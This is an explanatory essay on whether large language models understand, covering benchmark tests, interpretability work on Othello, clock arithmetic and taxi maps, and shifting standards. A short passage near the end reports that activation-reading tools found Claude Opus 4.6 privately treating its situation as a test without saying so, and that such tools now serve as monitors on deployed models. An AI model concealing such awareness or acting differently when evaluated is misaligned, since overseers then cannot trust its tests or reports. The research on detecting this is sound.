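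"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers marked 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they got 40% of the tasks wrong when writing an example that met given requirements, and 40% when editing a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. When they only had to say whether an example fitted, they were wrong about 28% of the time. (The published figure is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate on that task so that 1 would mean guessing.) GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme,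 and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

A model might have an odd but consistent idea of a concept. To check for this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a counterexample of a concept and later asked them which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, did so in under 2%. In another test, the models wrote questions, answered them and graded their own answers. Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected that answer when grading it.

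The researchers assumed that no human would fail like this, but they did not give the tasks to people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint and points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The strict definition adds to the problem. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets anything wrong about a concept after passing the keystone, and by that standard a person who can define a sonnet but once miscounts a line doesn't understand sonnets. Some of the material was also debatable. For the psychological biases, the models had to classify 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a person who understands the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with an expert about some of them.

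Even without a human baseline, the study shows that a correct definition from these models was poor evidence that they would use the concept correctly. When the researchers simulated a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications, models that passed it did only a little better on further examples.

No one seems to have published a rerun of this benchmark on 2026 models. The closest study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), measured how consistent each of ten models was with itself across 491 concepts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When models produced an example of a concept and then judged it, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.91 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.86. When they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answer it, Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which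 is hard to distinguish from chance.

A model can be consistent and wrong, as when it gives medical advice without saying when to seek urgent care and then approves that advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models also repeated more medical errors from a set that clinicians had confirmed. The association holds between models but not within any one of them, so it rests on only ten cases. It is still a reason not to treat consistency as a measure of understanding.

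### Centaur and the changed instructions

In 2025, Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a version of the open model Llama further trained on the results of 160 psychology experiments. Given a description of an experiment and a record of what a participant has done so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice. It also predicted the choices of people whose data were not used in its training. Binz and colleagues suggested that a single model might capture many aspects of human thought.

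Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported a retest that cast doubt on this. According to the article, researchers changed the questions to "Please choose option A", and Centaur kept giving the original answers. The experiment in Liu and Ding's *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2026), on which the article was based, was somewhat different. It had no option A, and its score measured how well Centaur predicted the choices people had actually made.

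Liu and Ding used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one of them, participants decide whether to plant various trees in a north or a south garden, press I to accept a tree or J to reject it, and learn from the points they receive. Liu and Ding altered the text that Centaur read in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of trees, key presses and points.
- They replaced the instructions with a false one, which told the model to output J every time, whatever the rest of the text said.
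- They deleted everything except the key presses.

Liu and Ding compared Centaur with specialised models that psychologists had built for each task. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks without the instructions or with a false instruction. Given only key presses, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

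The result with bare key presses is their best evidence. A model that predicts choices well without information about what the choices meant must be using patterns in the sequence, such as a tendency to repeat the last key or to alternate. The result with the false instruction is weaker evidence. The instruction was to press J every time, but the record below it showed that the participant wasn't doing so. Even a predictor that understood the instruction perfectly would therefore do best to ignore it. Deleting the instructions doesn't remove all the information about the task either, because the record describes much of it.

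Centaur also predicted best when the text was intact, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the retest shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the wider project, since it covered only four tasks. Liu and Ding did not test newer models. Centaur was also trained to predict people's behaviour, which is a different task from following instructions.

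### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string puzzles for studying analogy because they require so little knowledge. One puzzle asks what i j k l should change to if a b c d changes to a b c e, and most people say i j k m. Webb and colleagues gave a large set of these puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. The harder ones reversed the second string, doubled its letters or replaced them with numbers. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

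In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that GPT-3 might be reciting, since the alphabet in its usual order appears so often in its training data. They gave it a shuffled alphabet that begins x y l k w and later contains the run j r q a h. If x y l k changes to x y l w, replacing the last letter with the next one in the shuffled alphabet, then j r q a should change to j r q h. A solver that uses the ordinary alphabet would answer j r q b.

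For a larger test, described in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) built 28 alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols. They gave the puzzles to GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people. On the simplest puzzles, people stayed accurate in the strange alphabets, but the models' scores fell sharply. On harder ones, people and models both did badly even with the ordinary alphabet. For a version of the experiment with 136 participants, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives average scores of 75.3% for people, 48.8% for GPT-3, 35.0% for GPT-3.5 and 45.2% for GPT-4.

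Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models were failing at counting. To use an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to find each letter's position in a list, and LLMs of that period were notoriously bad at this. They tested GPT-4 on Hodel and West's alphabet with and without the ability to write and run code. GPT-4 did significantly worse than people without code, but there was no significant difference when it could use code. Nobody had told GPT-4 to use code or explained why positions mattered, and it used its programs only to look up letters' positions. Of its wrong answers, 46% followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example, as did 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

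This result is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the analogy, but it doesn't establish that counting was the obstacle. The version without code was told to give only the answer, whereas the version with code could reason in writing first, and usually did. Either the code or the written reasoning might have produced the improvement. The version with code attempted only 120 puzzles, too few to rule out a modest gap between it and people. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that their models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, which is most of the counting that the simplest puzzles need.

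Another of Lewis and Mitchell's results is harder to attribute to counting. In Webb's number grids, the missing entry was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position, people did as well as before but the models did much worse. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models. The models had evidently learned something about the grids that depended on the position of the missing entry but not on the use of digits.

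No one appears to have published results for 2026 models on shuffled alphabets. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small open models on three-letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. After two worked examples, both could usually replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Replacing the first letter with the previous one was harder. Google's Gemma got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter. Much larger models may do better, and these results don't show how any model would do with a shuffled alphabet.

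### Nested sentences

In the sentence "The boys that the dog that the girls feed chases run", each verb has to agree with a different noun, and the noun-verb pairs are nested. The girls feed, the dog chases and the boys run. Linguists have long used such sentences to test whether someone knows a grammatical rule or only makes each verb agree with the nearest noun.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over how well language models handle grammatical agreement in nested sentences. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed models on difficult cases. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. He repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompt, to match the help the people had been given. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than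 those the people had been tested on.

A fair comparison has to give people and LLMs similar help, and the first comparison did not. A defender of the first result could object that the examples did more than explain the task, because an LLM can pick up a pattern from a few examples. But people can also learn from practice and feedback, so the same doubt applies to them.

### Auxiliary oversight

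Millière and Rathkopf draw on both disputes to describe what they call auxiliary oversight, the mistake of assuming that an LLM lacks a competence whenever it fails a test of that competence. Animal researchers face the same problem with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a mark on an animal and watches whether it uses a mirror to remove the mark. An animal that recognises itself may leave the mark alone because it doesn't care about it. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three sources of such misleading failures in LLMs.

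A test may demand skills besides the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank examined whether models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". They compared asking a model which sentence was better English with checking which sentence it assigned the higher probability, and the second method often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar is a different skill from being sensitive to grammar, so a model may fail the question and still be sensitive to grammar. The nested-sentence test made a similar extra demand by omitting instructions, as did the alphabet puzzles, if Webb is right, by requiring counting. Such demands are easy to overlook because people may hardly notice them. For example, a person solving a letter puzzle can glance back at the alphabet.

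The model may also have too little computation available while it works. An LLM does a fixed amount of computing for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. If it has to answer immediately, it cannot solve some step-by-step problems, however good its training. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation. Geiping and colleagues separated this effect from the writing itself by building a model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. In one puzzle, someone putting glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few rounds of processing, and "glow sticks" after more rounds.

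Newer models show the same dependence. In *SubTokenTest* (2026), which covers tasks that depend on individual characters, the large models that reason before answering did better than those that don't, because they spelled words out as they reasoned. OpenAI's o4-mini became much less accurate when the testers reduced the amount of reasoning it could do. But longer reasoning does not always help. In the study of potemkin understanding, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, while its counterpart DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, got 36% wrong.

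Finally, a model may have a sound method that another process inside it disrupts. The clearest case is small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues found that such a network first memorises its training examples and later develops a general method. For a while it has both, and it keeps failing on new sums until the memorised answers fade. Zhong and colleagues found that even a fully trained network can contain several methods at once, which may interfere with one another.

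Whether a factor is auxiliary depends on what the competence includes. If reasoning by analogy means carrying a relation over to unfamiliar material, then keeping track of an unfamiliar order looks like part of the skill, and Webb's defence is weaker. Millière and Rathkopf propose asking whether the failure comes from the parts and operations that explain the system's successes or from some other part of it. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing how the system works, which a test score doesn't show. Their criticism is aimed only at people who treat failure as conclusive. Lewis and Mitchell's puzzles still gave some reason to doubt GPT-3's general ability, and Webb needed another experiment to answer that doubt, at least in part.

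### The argument from fragile behaviour

Many sceptics generalise from results like these. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis on tests of whether a system can tell which words refer to the same thing, concludes from models' inconsistent use of concepts that they lack a key part of human-like understanding. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call this reasoning the robustness strategy in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). The four of them, two at Google, defend a modest willingness to credit LLMs with states such as beliefs.

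They compare the strategy to the reasoning of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor reasonably begins to suspect that the student has memorised the questions or cheated. In general, a model with some capacity should perform well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough. If it fails at one such task, we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

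Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument can be informative. Their first objection is that a failure counts against a capacity only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. LLMs used to be bad at counting the r's in "strawberry". An LLM may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so its mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

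Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that people make systematic errors, and we don't conclude from these that they can't think. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. LLMs make a similar mistake with an old riddle, in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. LLMs still gave this answer to versions in which the mother had died or the surgeon was explicitly male. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that people and LLMs are both jumping from a familiar question to a learned answer.

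The comparison is limited, as they partly concede, because people are less likely to fall for the altered riddle. We also have independent evidence that people can reason carefully. For example, someone who missed the switch from Noah to Moses will usually see it at once when a friend points it out. The comparison therefore shows that a systematic error doesn't necessarily rule out a capacity, but it doesn't show that a particular model has one.

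Another difficulty is deciding how new a question must be. A common test of whether someone can track other people's mistaken beliefs is a short story in which one character doesn't know that an object has moved. If a model has read many such stories, changing the names hardly makes a new test, but a completely different scenario may. Sceptics ought to be able to say how different a test must be. People also do better on some problems when the wording is familiar, so a rule that disqualified every familiar form would also disqualify much human success.

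The last objection is that test results don't show which features of a human capacity are essential to it, and so don't show how far a model can depart from human performance and still have the capacity. For example, people tend to feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against something they believe. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system without it has no beliefs. If a belief is only whatever makes a system's assertions and choices predictable, a chess computer might have some.

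This matters more as models improve, because their remaining failures tend to be uneven. On *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3%, GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% with extended reasoning, and the older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Across all the models tested, the average was 95% on questions about growth and scale but only 40% on the two hardest kinds. A model with such uneven scores doesn't fit the tutor's story well, because the student in that story does no better than chance outside one set of tests. The robustness argument still gives a reason to doubt particular capacities, but not a general reason to doubt that the model understands anything.

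### What behaviour shows on each account

On an ability-based account, altered tests are direct evidence because they show what the system can do in a wider range of cases. GPT-3 could complete many letter strings in the ordinary alphabet but did much worse in an unfamiliar one, so it had a narrow ability and lacked much of a wider one. GPT-4 had the wider ability at roughly the human level, but only when it could reason in writing and run programs. Supporters of this account have to say which abilities and what help they mean, but they need not decide which result reveals the "real" GPT-4. They can also treat understanding as a matter of degree. A model that writes a correct example of a concept 60% of the time has a partial grasp of it, whether or not any person's grasp is patchy in the same way.

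On a model-based account, the same tests are indirect evidence about a system's internal processes, and they can rule out some possibilities. If Centaur predicts choices from key presses alone, those predictions can't come from a representation of the garden or its trees. GPT-4o repeatedly contradicted its own examples, so a single, stable representation of the concept is unlikely to have guided both its writing and its judging. But success can't identify one inner structure. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues, in the case of Centaur, that a system that thinks and one that doesn't can score the same if the only evidence is a match with human choices. An inner process unlike the human one is a reason to reject a success only if it is also less general. Millière and Rathkopf call the opposite assumption mechanistic chauvinism.

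A system can also fail a test despite having the right structure. The network that learned clock arithmetic still got new sums wrong after it had developed a general method for them. Its answers gave no sign of the method, which Nanda and colleagues found by examining the network's internals.

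## Evidence from inside the model

Engineers can record every number that a neural network computes, which nobody can do for a living brain. It is harder to find out what the numbers stand for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have done this in detail for a few small networks and in part for some large ones. Their findings matter most under model-based accounts of understanding.

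### Reading a network, then changing it

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. Researchers train a probe to find out whether the activations at some layer carry a particular piece of information, such as whether a text is about cats. A probe is a small separate program that predicts this information from the activations. They train it on examples for which they know the answer and then test it on new ones.

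Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, with an imaginary network of three neurons whose average activations across many texts about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To score a new text, the probe multiplies each of the text's activations by the matching average and adds up the results. A text with activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.56 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.70. One with 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores only 0.08, so a cut-off between the two scores would separate them. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network and can pick up more complicated patterns.

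An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Activations carry traces of much of the input, whether or not anything later in the network depends on them. Probes do better than guessing even on an untrained network with random connections. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from those traces. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz compare this to probing a climate model. A program with the right background knowledge could find jet streams in the model's numbers even if no variable in the model stands for a jet stream, and few people would say that the climate model understands jet streams.

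Researchers therefore change the activations so that the probe would report something different, let the network carry on from there, and check whether its output changes as it should if the network relies on that information. Beckmann and Queloz borrow an analogy in which two friends play a board game by calling out their moves, and a crow that can't see the board begins to call out legal moves too. The friends find seeds on its perch laid out like the current position, which might be a coincidence. But when they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

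### A board the network never saw

The game in the analogy is Othello, and the crow stands for a network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to predict moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of each disc on the board.

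The network received only lists of moves, such as E3, D3, C5, from 20 million games in which a computer had picked legal moves at random. Nobody gave it the rules or any sign that there was a board, and the names of the squares were 60 different symbols. After training, its preferred next move in unseen games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it wasn't remembering games, Li and colleagues trained a second copy without the games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the second copy's error rate was just 0.02%.

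Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best nonlinear probe had an error rate of about 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%. It was therefore still possible that the network did not represent the board and that the nonlinear probe was computing much of it.

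*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they classified discs by colour. Which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, and this changes every turn even when the colours don't. Linear probes trained to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. The earlier failure was therefore weak evidence that the network lacked a representation of the board, much as failing a test is weak evidence that someone lacks an ability when the test also demands something else.

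Both groups also changed the network's activations to see whether its predictions would follow. Nanda and colleagues made one addition at each layer, x′ = x + αd, where x is the list of activations, d is the direction the probe had found for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the push. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Across 1,000 test positions, the average was 2.72 errors without the push and 0.10 with it. When the push erased a disc, the average was 0.02. The edits in Li's original experiment worked even when they produced a board that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have been recalling what usually follows such positions.

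This is about as good as evidence for a world model gets, but the board doesn't fully explain the network's moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. They suggest that the network also has simpler methods that suffice when few squares are empty and most of them are legal. Beckmann and Queloz take this to mean that the network relies on the board less consistently late in the game. However, edits to the board in late positions still worked almost as well as in other positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use the board and the simpler methods together. Lin and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz also describe, found other narrow rules, including some carried out by neurons that track how far the game has gone and favour moves common at that stage.

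Othello is also an unusually easy world to model. A list of moves completely determines the position, whereas a patient's notes leave out most of what is happening in the patient. Beckmann and Queloz call the network a "fruit fly" experiment for this reason, and warn against assuming that LLMs track the wider world in the same way.

### Addition by rotation

Before the Othello work, Neel Nanda's group trained a network on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 126 − 113 = 13. The training data included some of the 12,769 possible sums with their answers, but not the rule. The network soon got all of these sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

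Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. In the clock network, it happened only when training included a penalty on large connection strengths, which works against storing thousands of separate answers.

Nanda's group found that the network treats each number as a turn around a circle. With 113 steps to the full circle, 55 is a turn of about 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of about 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. Completing the full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113, so the network needs no separate subtraction step. It computes the combined turn with the school formulas for adding angles, such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which need only multiplication and addition.

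The network then scores every candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the combined turn. The correct answer, 13, scores 1. But 14 is only about 3.2 degrees away and scores 0.998, so this circle barely separates the two. The network separates them better by doing the same sum on five circles that turn at different speeds. On a circle that turns 20 times as fast, for example, 14 is about 64 degrees away and scores only 0.44. The fast circle also gives some wrong answers high scores, such as 0.998 for 30, but 30 scores just 0.59 on the slow circle. The network adds up the scores from all five circles, and only the correct answer scores high on every one.

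To find out when the method appeared, the researchers disabled parts of the network at different stages of training. They removed the rotating parts to test the memorised answers alone, then removed everything else to test the rotation alone. This showed that the general method had formed before accuracy jumped. The jump came as the penalty on large connections removed the memorised answers.

### A street map with impossible roads

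A network can also predict well without a coherent model of its subject. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, showed this with networks trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in New York. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, a network had to predict the next turn, and its prediction was almost always a legal one. A probe of its activations could also usually identify the junction the taxi had reached. By the standards researchers had mostly used until then, these results showed that the network had a map.

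Vafa and colleagues set a stricter standard. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world that is ideally a homomorphism, meaning it preserves structure. For the taxi, suppose that f(s) is the network's code for being at junction s. Taking turn t from s should then always produce the same new code, whatever route the taxi took to s. Two routes that end at the same junction with the same destination should therefore allow exactly the same continuations, and routes that end at different junctions should generally allow different ones.

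The networks often failed this test. Those that had learned from shortest or nearly shortest routes usually accepted some continuation after one route but rejected it after another that led to the same place. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' predictions contained roads running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Probing had missed this because a probe checks one route at a time, and the inconsistency appears only between routes.

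The faults in the map made the networks bad at handling detours. When Vafa and colleagues forced them to take detours at a rate of just 1%, the share of valid trips fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. People's mental maps of cities are also distorted, but drivers can normally get round a closed road.

Training data mattered as well. Networks trained on random wandering through the streets had more consistent maps than those trained on efficient routes, though still not good ones. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference with Othello, where a network trained on random games passed the test of consistency almost perfectly but one trained on games between expert players did not. Random play includes the bad moves that experts avoid, so it gives more information about what the rules allow. The familiar Othello result therefore comes from a network with favourable training data, and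 people who cite it as evidence about LLMs in general have to argue that ordinary text is as informative about its subjects as random games are about the rules of Othello.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that "understanding" in LLMs comes in three kinds, each depending on a different sort of internal organisation. All three are ways of grasping connections.

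Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. One example comes from Anthropic researchers who studied the LLM Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe each list of the model's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. One feature was strongly active for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input named or described it, in English or another language, or showed a picture of it. Other bridges activated the feature only weakly. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude steered conversations towards the bridge and, when asked about its physical form, claimed to be the bridge.

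A sceptic can object that any system that predicts text about bridges efficiently will have some internal quantity that varies with bridges, and that this doesn't make the quantity about bridges in the way a person's concept is. Beckmann and Queloz answer with a stricter standard, under which a feature represents something only if it helps to cause the model's behaviour towards that thing and this explains why the model succeeds. The experiment meets part of this standard, because forcing the feature to ten times its maximum shows that it can make the model talk about the bridge. It is less clear evidence of what the feature does when the model is working normally. Some philosophers also require that a concept can be applied wrongly. Mollo and Millière argue that LLMs meet this requirement, because training selects internal states for doing particular jobs, and a state can do its job badly.

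State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, and the Othello network is the main example. An LLM can also store a fixed connection, such as the one between Marie Curie and physics, but the Othello network has to update its representation of the board after every move. Principled understanding connects many facts under a rule that generates them, as in the network that stopped relying on memorised sums and began computing them by rotation.

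Two of the three examples are small networks that perform a single task. For large models, Beckmann and Queloz cite studies that found similar methods for ordinary addition, comparing numbers and detecting when a line of text is about to reach its maximum length. These skills are narrow and don't show that an LLM has a principled grasp of economics or medicine.

Beckmann and Queloz also stress that an LLM runs many methods of very different quality at once on a single task, and their combined effect produces the answer. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 uses one pathway that favours sports in general, because of the words "plays" and "sport", and another that connects Jordan with basketball. Merullo and colleagues separated some of the better methods from the worse ones by removing the parts of a model that mattered only for a few inputs. The model lost much of its ability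 to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

There may therefore be no single answer to whether a given model understands a given subject. The model could have both a sound method and a shallow shortcut, and use one or the other depending on the question. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people also rely on shortcuts, but think people differ from models because they can notice and override a shortcut, and because they try to explain many things with few principles. This is plainly true of scientists at their best, but it is less clear how often it is true of other people.

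### Addition that no school teaches

To add 36 and 59, a schoolchild adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1 and adds the tens. Claude 3.5 gets 95 by combining three mechanisms. One estimates the sum at roughly 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and a third works out that its last two digits are 95. Because this isn't the method taught in school, people might conclude that the model isn't really adding.

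This is the mechanistic chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf warn against. They judge a method by its generality, regardless of whether it resembles the human one. The rotating network is a stronger case than Claude, because its method is even stranger and covers every sum on its clock. A person working through all 12,769 sums by hand would almost certainly make mistakes.

One objection is that human thought is the only sensible standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinkers who use language and LLMs learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin with human abilities. But they think these abilities should guide the search for a competence in LLMs without determining what counts as having it. If the definition of addition includes the human method, then a machine that uses another method can't add by definition, and no experiment could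 show otherwise.

But knowing a system's method can be useful whether or not the method is humanlike, because it helps predict where the system will fail. Someone who knew that one system added using a table of memorised sums and another used rotation could say in advance which would fail on new sums, even if their scores so far were equal. The taxi networks almost always gave legal directions on ordinary trips, but the faults in their implied map were a good reason to expect trouble with detours. Test scores reveal such weaknesses only if someone thinks to test for them.

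In language models, for example, researchers found a mechanism that correctly handles the logical form of an argument, and others that respond to its subject matter and can outweigh the first. A model is less likely to accept a valid argument whose premises imply that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one about apples and fruit. A user who knew about both kinds of mechanism could expect the model to be least reliable when valid reasoning leads to a surprising conclusion, which is often when people most want help.

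This reason for caring about mechanism applies to people too. A student who has memorised the answers to past papers is using a human method, but a bad one. Millière and Rathkopf could accept this, since they want researchers to examine how general a method is. They disagree with people who treat a difference from humans as sufficient evidence. These experiments don't address whether a system with a perfectly general method might still lack understanding because it isn't conscious or has had no contact with its subject.

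### How much researchers can see

Researchers studying Othello and modular addition knew what they were looking for. In Othello, a computer can work out the true position after any list of moves, so they could check a probe against all 64 squares. Most of what people ask an LLM about has no comparable set of correct answers to check against.

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way round this, because they extract features without a list of what to find. Astral Codex Ten recounts that by 2024 and 2025 the results had become less clear. Different teams extracted different features from the same model, and features that looked precise turned out to be vague. A feature that researchers thought represented God might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God. Sparse autoencoders also generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as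 detecting lies. These results are a reason for some caution about the bridge feature, although the researchers who found it did test how specific it was.

Two of the leading research groups have since changed their aims. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems. Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that the team's main goal for years, a complete account of a model's mechanisms, has proved difficult, and that the team now prioritises work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. As this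 continues, a model's written steps will be a poorer guide to how it reached an answer, and looking inside the model will matter more.

Some researchers are more hopeful. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata thinks the evidence for this came mostly from older designs and weak tools, and his working hypothesis is that most neurons in today's largest models are intelligible. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, found that a neuron's behaviour can usually be described briefly and predicted. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, reached a similar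 result. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

These findings make it easier to say what the parts of a model do. But Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so a single fact still depends on many parts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the reactions to Cammarata's essay in *I Can See Everything*, considers it an important advance that some enthusiasts have oversold. He doesn't think it means researchers will soon be able to explain whole models. A list of what every neuron in the taxi network responds to might not have revealed the impossible roads, which someone found only by comparing how the network treated different routes.

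*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which a model translates activations into ordinary language. One copy of an LLM turns a list of activations into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning it.

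A description can help rebuild the activations without meaning what a human reader takes it to mean, and nothing in the training directly rewards faithful explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, including changes to the model's prompts. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its deployed models, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

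## How the standard changed when machines met it

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1950 that if a machine played good chess, people would have to either admit that machines might think or narrow what they meant by thinking. People have since faced much the same choice over conversation and, in 2026, over research mathematics. Critics often complain that sceptics narrow the meaning every time, as in the Scientific American headline *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

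Changing a standard is not a fault in itself. A teacher who finds that pupils pass her exam by memorising old papers ought to write a new exam. But someone who has found a real flaw and someone who will never accept any result both begin by rejecting a test that a machine has just passed. Three questions help to tell them apart:

- Did the people who now reject the test ever treat a pass as sufficient? If they always said it wasn't, they haven't moved.
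- Can they state the flaw without mentioning that a machine passed? "A machine can do it" is a flaw only to someone who has already decided that machines don't understand.
- Do most humans meet the new standard? Most humans understand a great many things, so a standard that most of them fail can't be a condition of understanding in general.

### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have to be generally intelligent, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. The book also includes the remark "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," which Hofstadter called Tesler's Theorem after the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

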